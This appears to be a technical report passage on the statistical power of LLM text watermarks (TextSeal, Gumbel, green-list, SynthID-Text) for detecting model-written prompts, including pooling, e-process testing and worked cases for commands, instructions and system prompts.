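*TextSeal* weights tokens by entropy, which it estimates with a helper language model. The weights range from 0.1 where the choice of token was least open in the text to 1 where it was most open. In one comparison, the median p-value was about 1 in 60,000 without weights, about 1 in 1.6 million with weights from a compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model, and about 1 in 160 million with weights from the 27-billion-parameter model that wrote the text. Matching the unweighted p-value would therefore take roughly a quarter less text with the compressed model's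 weights and roughly two fifths less with the larger model's.

A pasted prompt would probably benefit less. The helper model's input is only the snippet, so it may treat a sentence the user dictated word for word as an open choice. The weights also depend on the most and least open choices in the text, which vary more between short snippets.

The researchers checked their p-values on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The measured false-positive rates did not exceed the nominal ones with or without entropy weights, and without the weights they followed the nominal rates closely down to about 1 in 10,000. The gamma curve used for the p-values is a good approximation at 256 tokens, but it is less accurate for short texts and strict thresholds. With 16 scored tokens, the default mix of keys and no entropy weights, a nominal rate of one in a million is actually about 1.5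 in a million.

The entropy weights also explain most of *TextSeal*'s lead over SynthID-Text and the plain Gumbel scheme on the mathematical solutions. The average p-value exponent (an exponent of 33 means a p-value of 10⁻³³) was about 33 for *TextSeal* with the weights, 15 for the Gumbel scheme and 14 for SynthID-Text. The Gumbel scheme scored slightly higher than SynthID-Text on shorter solutions, so its signal per token was stronger. A tester could apply similar weights to SynthID-Text's scores.

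### Adding up several prompts

With a four-token window, ten 20-token prompts have 160 scored tokens in total, while a single 200-token prompt has 196. If the ten prompts all carry the same watermark, the tester can add up their scores and test the total as if it came from one text. The table shows the power with the log score.

| 20-token prompts | Scored tokens | Even-choice text, 1% | Even-choice text, one in a million | One-in-four text, 1% |
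|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 57% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 | 160 | over 99% | over 99% | 25% |

For one-in-four text, 90% power takes about 48 prompts at a 1% false-positive rate and about 130 at one in a million.

*TextSeal* shows that pooling can reveal a very weak signal. The researchers trained a small model on the watermarked mathematical solutions and tested whether its predictions had shifted towards tokens favoured by the key. For the plain Gumbel scheme, the average shift was less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per token, but pooling more than a million tokens still gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵.

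Pooling requires the same key for all the prompts, or a record of which key belongs to which prompt. A tester who tries several keys must correct for that, as before. The tester also has to choose the prompts without looking at their watermark scores. Selecting by sender, date or writing style is fine, because unmarked text scores the same on average whatever its style. Picking the ten highest-scoring prompts out of a hundred would make almost any source look suspicious.

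Repeated contexts count only once across the whole pool. Suppose ten 20-token prompts all start with the same ten tokens, as they might if a model filled in a template. The first prompt adds 16 scored tokens and each of the others adds at most ten, so the total is at most 106 instead of 160.

#### When only some prompts are marked

People usually write some of their prompts themselves. If only a share q of the pooled tokens is marked, the average signal per token is multiplied by q, so a summed score needs about 1/q² times as many tokens. This is roughly four times as many if half are marked and 100 times as many if a tenth are.

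The rule slightly underestimates how much text the log score needs, because the scores of unmarked tokens vary more than those of marked ones. In the even-choice text at a 1% false-positive rate, 90% power requires two 20-token prompts if all the tokens are marked, 11 if half are, and about 310 if a tenth are.

Long prompts are better tested separately if only a few are marked. Suppose one of ten 200-token prompts is marked even-choice text. Testing each prompt at a false-positive rate of 0.1% finds the marked one almost every time, and the false-positive rate across all ten tests is 1%. The summed score finds it only 47% of the time, because the other nine prompts dilute its signal. For 20-token prompts, separate tests rarely help because each one is too weak.

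### Estimating the marked share

A high total score does not reveal how many of the prompts are marked. The tester needs to know how high fully marked prompts of the same kind would score:

marked share = (observed average − unmarked average) / (marked average − unmarked average)

Under the log score, −ln U averages 1 in unmarked text and 0.5 in marked even-choice text. If the marked prompts are even-choice text, an average of 0.9 over 1,000 prompts with 16 scored tokens each means that 20% of the prompts are marked, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. But marked one-in-four text averages 0.875, so if the marked prompts are of that kind, the same 0.9 means that 80% are marked. More prompts would reduce the random error but would not show which estimate is right.

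Chai and Wang (2026), in *Sample Complexities of Estimating Gumbel–Max Watermark Proportions*, studied this problem for a tester who has no fully marked samples for comparison. They assume only that the model never gives a token a probability above some limit. In the worst case, halving their estimator's error takes about 6 times as much data if the limit is 50%, 35 times if it is 90% and more than 50,000 times if it is 99%, compared with four times in ordinary statistics. They also prove that no estimator using only the U values of the chosen tokens can do fundamentally better.

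A detector could also use the U values of the tokens the model did not choose. Chai and Wang show that halving the error then takes only four times as much data. However, the initial amount of data needed grows exponentially with vocabulary size. With 32,000 tokens and a limit of 50%, the formula contains the factor 2³¹⁹⁹⁹, so this result has no practical use for language models.

A provider can avoid much of the difficulty by generating marked prompts with its own model and measuring their average score, which an outside tester who has only the pasted prompts usually can't do. The provider still has to guess what people asked for, because how much the wording can vary depends on the request.

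### Testing while prompts keep arriving

A tester who follows a source over time may want to check the total after every new prompt and stop as soon as the result is significant. With ordinary p-values, this raises the false-positive rate, because each check gives an unmarked source another chance to cross the threshold. At a 1% threshold, the chance of at least one false flag is about 4% after ten equally spaced checks. If the checks continue forever, a false flag is certain eventually.

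The tester could fix the number of checks in advance and divide the threshold among them. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) offers a method that doesn't require fixing that number. It gives each token an e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 in unmarked text. The tester multiplies the e-values as the tokens arrive, and the running product is an e-process.

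The product works like the balance of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the watermark at every token. Without a watermark, the bets are not profitable on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A tester who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can therefore check after every token and flag the source when the product reaches 100, or a million for a one-in-a-million rate.

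For the even-choice text under the Gumbel scheme, 2U is a suitable e-value. It averages exactly 1 in unmarked text. A token with a U of 0.9 multiplies the product by 1.8, and one with a U of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.4. In marked text, the logarithm of the product rises by an average of 0.193 per token, so the product reaches 100 after about 25 tokens, or two 20-token prompts, and a million after about 73 tokens, or five prompts.

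Being able to stop at any time reduces the test's power. After 30 tokens of marked even-choice text, the product has reached 100 in only a little over 70% of cases, while a test planned for exactly 30 tokens has 90% power. The ordinary test is therefore better for one complete prompt, and the e-process is better suited to a source that keeps sending prompts.

The size of the bets also matters. In the one-in-four text, an e-value of 2U loses so much on the forced tokens that the product shrinks even though the source is watermarked. With a smaller bet, an e-value of 1 + 0.25 × (2U − 1), the product reaches 100 after about 440 tokens on average, or 28 prompts. A tester does not know the right size in advance, so Su and colleagues adjust the bets based on the tokens seen so far.

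They also prove that, for every distortion-free watermark, the logarithm of the product cannot grow faster on average than the entropy of the text. For the even-choice text, the product therefore needs at least 6.6 tokens on average to reach 100 and 20 to reach a million, which closely matches the earlier limit on detection power. A bet must use the model's probabilities to achieve this growth. Using 2U alone gives about 28% of that growth.

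### From a source to a single message

A significant pooled result is evidence that at least one of the source's messages contains text generated with the watermark key. The source might be one person, an account that several people share, or a program that forwards other people's prompts. A single long watermarked message can make the pooled result significant, so the tester should repeat the test without the highest-scoring message.

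The pooled result does not identify which messages are marked, but it can change the prior probability that each one is. Suppose a provider has good reference texts and estimates that 20% of a source's prompts are marked. For 20-token prompts of the one-in-four kind, an individual test catches 3% of the marked ones at a 1% false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, a flagged prompt then has about a 43% chance of being marked, and one that passes has just under a 20% chance, almost the same as before the test. More than half of the individual flags would be wrong, even if the pooled p-value were one in a billion.

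## Applying the counts to a command, an instruction and a system prompt

To apply the token counts to a real prompt, a tester has to assume how freely the model could word it. Three studies help with this assumption because each ran several watermarks on the same texts. None of them tested watermarks on prompts or terminal commands, so the three cases below combine calculated results with measurements on other kinds of text.

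### Several schemes on the same texts

Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Mark My Words*, compared the green-list and Gumbel schemes with two other watermarks. They had Llama-2-7B-chat write 100 book reports, 100 short stories and 100 fake news articles of up to 1,024 tokens each. They tested longer and longer openings of each text at a 2% false-positive rate until the test detected the watermark, and took the median of those detection lengths.

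At temperatures from 0 to 0.7, the green-list scheme needed about 60 to 80 tokens, fewer than any other scheme. At a temperature of 1, the Gumbel scheme was slightly better. The green-list scheme did well at low temperatures because Piet and colleagues used a boost of 4 or 5 and added it before the temperature adjustment. At a temperature of 0.7, that adjustment turns a boost of 4 into 5.7. If two words would otherwise have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and only the second is green, this boost raises the second word's probability to 97%. The distortion-free schemes can't strengthen their signal by shifting the model's probabilities in this way.

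The researchers considered only settings that lowered text quality by at most 1%, but Llama-2-7B-chat itself rated the quality, and substituting words harms a story less than it harms a command.

The figure of 60 to 80 tokens is also too low for a tester who wants to catch most marked prompts, because it is a median and half of the texts needed more. Testing every opening in turn and stopping at the first one that passes raises the false-positive rate to several times the nominal 2%.

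Even with the large boosts, the chat model's text was fairly predictable. An opening with 70 scored tokens passes at the 2% rate if 45 of them (64%) are green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated news continuations with a base model, and 80% of the tokens were green with a boost of only 2.

#### Web text and questions

*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* covers the Gumbel scheme and SynthID-Text. OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1-8B continued 1,000 web texts from their first 50 tokens and answered 1,000 questions that call for long explanations. The table shows the average power over the three models at a 1% false-positive rate. For each scheme, the table uses the best score among those that add up the evidence from each token.

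| Text | Temperature | Tokens | Gumbel scheme | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.7 | 200 | 99% | 97% |
| Web text | 0.3 | 200 | 82% | 41% |
| Web text | 0.3 | 400 | 85% | 56% |
| Answers | 0.7 | 200 | 93% | 94% |
| Answers | 0.3 | 200 | 54% | 40% |
| Answers | 0.3 | 400 | 60% | 51% |

These rates at a temperature of 0.7 are much higher than the 85% that SynthID-Text reached on 400-token answers from Gemma 7B in the *Nature* experiments. The models and tasks probably explain most of the difference. A model that continues a web page has more plausible next tokens to choose from than one trained to answer a request, and the OPT models are old and spread probability over more tokens.

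At a temperature of 0.3, doubling the length raised the power much less than the square-root rule predicts. These models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, and a repeated sentence adds no new evidence. In one answer, Llama 3.1-8B produced little more than the number 1 and a semicolon over and over.

The study mainly proposes using goodness-of-fit tests alongside the summed scores. Such a test compares the whole distribution of token scores with the distribution expected in unmarked text. The chi-squared test, for example, divides the possible scores into ranges and counts how many tokens fall into each. On 400-token web texts at a temperature of 0.3, it reduced the share of missed texts from 15% to 3% for the Gumbel scheme and from 44% to 10% for SynthID-Text.

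Much of that gain comes from repetition, because identical scores pile up in the same range. After the researchers removed the repeats, the new tests did about as well as the sums. They warn that repetitive human writing could be wrongly flagged as watermarked, such as a sports page in their data that contains "during the second half" 15 times. A 40-token instruction rarely repeats itself, so these low-temperature results give little reason to expect a similar gain on short prompts.

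#### Rewritten text

People often ask a model to improve a prompt they have already written. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* is the closest of the three studies to this situation because its models added a watermark while rewording existing text. Under ordinary sampling, the Gumbel scheme gave the best balance between text quality and detection, ahead of SynthID-Text and the green-list scheme.

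The watermark signal was weak for the amount of text. When Llama-3.1-8B reworded English Wikipedia passages with the Gumbel scheme at a temperature of 0.8, outputs of 400 to 600 tokens had a median p-value of about 1.5%, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate would miss more than half of them. The median fell to about 1 in 6,500 at a temperature of 1 and 7 in a billion at 1.2. At the lower temperatures, the watermark was harder to detect in French than in English, with a median p-value of 15% at 0.8.

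A model that rewords a passage has to keep its meaning, names and facts, which leaves fewer choices of wording than writing from scratch. Larger models also tended to give a weaker signal. These results suggest that a tester should treat reworded prompts separately from those written from scratch, even if both came from the same model.

### Choosing lengths for the cases

The cases assume 10 tokens for a command, 40 for an instruction and 600 for a system prompt. These lengths are illustrative, not averages from real traffic. A company can measure the lengths in its own traffic, and an outside tester can measure them in public collections of chatbot conversations such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

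The median and upper percentiles are more useful for this than the mean, because a few pasted documents can raise the mean far above the typical length. If 90 of 100 prompts have 20 tokens and the other 10 have 2,000, the mean is 218 tokens, but a test designed for 218 tokens would miss most marked prompts.

The share of prompts that are model-written cannot be determined from token counts, and chat logs usually do not record whether the user typed a prompt or copied it from another model. This share affects how reliable a flag is, but not the detection power in these cases.

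### The assumptions for each case

In all three cases, the model's watermark was on, the tester has the right key, and the user pasted the text without changes. All three schemes use a four-token context window. The green list contains half the vocabulary and has a boost of 2. The Gumbel test uses the exponential score, and the SynthID-Text test uses 30 layers and the weighted mean.

#### A command of ten tokens

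The earlier estimate for a command that deletes old log files was based on five choices between two options, with the model taking its preferred option 80% of the time. Over ten tokens, this averages 0.25 nats of entropy per token. The figure is a rough estimate from the ways such a command can vary, not a measurement.

The first four tokens lack the context needed to score them, which leaves six scored tokens. Suppose three of the five choices are among those six. The scored part then has only eight possible versions, and the most likely one has a probability of 51%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the limit on power is about 8%, down from 22% for the whole command, because the two choices in the unscored part no longer help. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the limit is 0.0008%.

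#### An instruction of 40 tokens

Suppose a model writes the following instruction, which has 40 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one:

"Summarise the attached report in three bullet points for a customer who has not read it. Use plain English, leave out internal project names and end with one question the customer should ask before signing the contract."

No sequence of four tokens occurs twice, so the test scores 36 tokens. The calculation treats each token as a choice between two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%, which has an entropy of 0.325 nats (0.47 bits). Of the running examples, this text is the most similar to the answers from Gemma 7B in the *Nature* experiments. The 36 tokens have about 17 bits of entropy in total, so the test's power can be at most 99% at a 1% false-positive rate and at most 36% at a rate of one in a million.

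#### A system prompt of 600 tokens

A system prompt for a support chatbot might describe the company, the tone of the replies and the cases a person should handle. Such prompts tend to repeat headings and phrases such as "If the customer asks about". If 46 tokens in a 600-token prompt follow a repeated context, excluding them and the four tokens at the start leaves 550 tokens to score.

At 0.325 nats per token, as before, the total is about 258 bits. This is far more than any of these tests needs, so the limit on the detection rate is practically 100% even at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

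### Results

Every figure in this table is calculated. The limit applies to distortion-free watermarks, so the green-list scheme could in principle exceed it.

| Text | False-positive rate | Limit on power | Green list | Gumbel | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command, 6 scored tokens | 1% | 8% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Command, 6 scored tokens | 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 0% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
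| Instruction, 36 scored tokens | 1% | 99% | 11% | 19% | 18% |
| Instruction, 36 scored tokens | 1 in a million | 36% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| System prompt, 550 scored tokens | 1% | 100% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| System prompt, 550 scored tokens | 1 in a million | 100% | 62% | 78% | 80% |

#### The command

As calculated earlier, the green-list test cannot flag a command with only six scored tokens at either rate. The other two tests flag about 3% of marked commands and 1% of unmarked ones. If 5% of commands carry the watermark, about one flag in eight is correct.

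The closest measurements are for program code. In the rephrasing study, Llama models reworded 1,138 short Python programs with the Gumbel scheme. The programs came from two collections, one averaging 80 tokens per program and the other 180. At a temperature of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the test detected the watermark in 0% to 4% of the reworded programs, depending on the model.

For the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, the median p-value was 0.42, slightly below the 0.5 expected for unmarked text. Raising the temperature to 1.4 still left its detection rate at 0%. The same change raised Llama-3.1-8B's detection rate from 4% to 41%, but the share of its programs that worked fell from 92% to 71%.

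In code, the watermark signal can come from the choice of variable names. When the 8B model reworded one function, it renamed the variables "number", "verdict" and "divisor" to "n", "result" and "i". The 57-token function got a p-value of 0.3%, which would pass a test at 1% but not one at 0.1%. A typical terminal command has no variables to rename, because the program it calls fixes the option names.

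The task was harder than writing new code because the model had to preserve what an existing program did. But the samples averaged roughly 8 to 18 times the length of the command. The samples make the calculated 3% plausible but don't confirm it.

#### The instruction

At a 1% false-positive rate, the tests detect fewer than one in five watermarked instructions, although the upper limit on the detection rate is 99%. Scoring each token separately loses most of the evidence. If 5% of the instructions in a stream are watermarked, about half of the instructions that the Gumbel test flags are watermarked.

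Dathathri and colleagues' experiments support a figure of this size. In their most favourable setting, SynthID-Text detected around 30% of marked texts at 50 tokens and a 1% false-positive rate. The same calculation for a 50-token text of 90/10 choices gives 23%. Piet and colleagues' results also support it, since half of their texts needed more than 60 to 80 tokens even with a higher permitted error rate and a much larger boost.

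#### The system prompt

The system prompt is long enough for all three tests at a 1% false-positive rate. At one in a million, they still catch 62% to 80% of marked copies, so the stricter threshold is practical here.

The 90/10 assumption is pessimistic for open-ended writing. At 250 tokens and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it gives a power of 12% for SynthID-Text with a plain mean. *More Haste, Less Speed* measured 44% on stories from Llama-3-70B and 84% on web text from Llama-3.2-3B.

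The estimate based on 90/10 choices is optimistic for a prompt that a model has only polished. It gives the Gumbel test a median p-value of about 6 in 100 million for 500 tokens, but the reworded Wikipedia passages of similar length had median p-values of 1.5% at a temperature of 0.8 and about 1 in 6,500 at a temperature of 1. A company that asks a model to tidy its existing support policy would probably get a system prompt like these passages. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the test would miss most such prompts.

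The choice of key also starts to matter at this length. The rephrasing study points out that any fixed key favours some common word sequences, so the green share of ordinary writing may be 50.5% instead of 50%. This shift would triple a false-positive rate of one in a million on 550 tokens, but hardly change it on a 40-token instruction. The researchers tried 50 keys for each combination of scheme and tokeniser, kept the one whose p-values on unmarked text came closest to the expected distribution, and then checked the false-positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

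### Changing the assumptions

The next table repeats the calculation for three changes. Each range covers the three schemes.

| Change | Instruction, 1% | System prompt, 1% | System prompt, 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11–19% | over 99% | 62–80% |
| Temperature doubled | 30–64% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Half the entropy | 3–6% | 58–71% | 1–3% |
| A fifth of the tokens edited | 2–4% | 25–34% | under 1% |

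#### Higher temperature

Doubling the temperature turns a 90/10 choice into a 75/25 choice. SynthID-Text benefits most and detects 64% of marked instructions, compared with 46% for the Gumbel scheme and 30% for the green list. Part of the difference arises because the weighted mean score suits these more even choices better than the exponential score does. The calculation keeps the green list's effective boost at 2. If the provider adds the boost before adjusting the temperature, as Piet and colleagues did, a higher temperature also weakens it.

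Chatbot users usually cannot change the temperature, and developers who need reliable instructions may prefer a low one. The first row is therefore a better guide than the second for most pasted prompts.

#### Less entropy

In the third row, every second token is forced and the others are 90/10 choices. This could happen if the model copied half of the text from the user's draft or a company document. The watermark in the system prompt would still often be detected at a 1% false-positive rate, but almost never at one in a million.

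A tester cannot see this from the prompt itself, so the stricter test's result may depend more on the user's original request than on the watermarking scheme.

#### Edits

If a user replaces a fifth of the tokens at random, only 33% of the scored tokens keep their signal with a four-token window. Edits in a real prompt tend to cluster, as when the user inserts a product name or rewrites one sentence. Clustered edits disrupt fewer contexts than the same number of scattered edits, so the last row is close to the worst case for this amount of editing.

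In the goodness-of-fit study, the researchers replaced 20% of the words in 300-token web texts with synonyms. The Gumbel test still detected 99.5% of the texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and the SynthID-Text test detected 94.5%. By contrast, the calculated power of the Gumbel test is only 19% for 300 tokens of 90/10 choices with a fifth of them edited. The models in the study generated text at a temperature of 1 and could continue a web page in many ways, so each surviving token carried much more evidence than a 90/10 choice does.

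Rewording by another model changes more of the text. When Piet and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase watermarked texts, this removed the watermark in at least 60% of cases for the two best schemes. Translation into Russian and back removed it in fewer than 40% of cases at all but one temperature. They ran these attacks on full outputs of up to 1,024 tokens, so a detector would be much less likely to find the watermark in a reworded 40-token instruction.

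None of the three changes makes the command detectable. Even if its three scored choices were perfectly balanced, the command would have only eight versions, which would keep the limit at 8% for a 1% false-positive rate. The tester would need a command with more possible wordings, or several commands from the same source.
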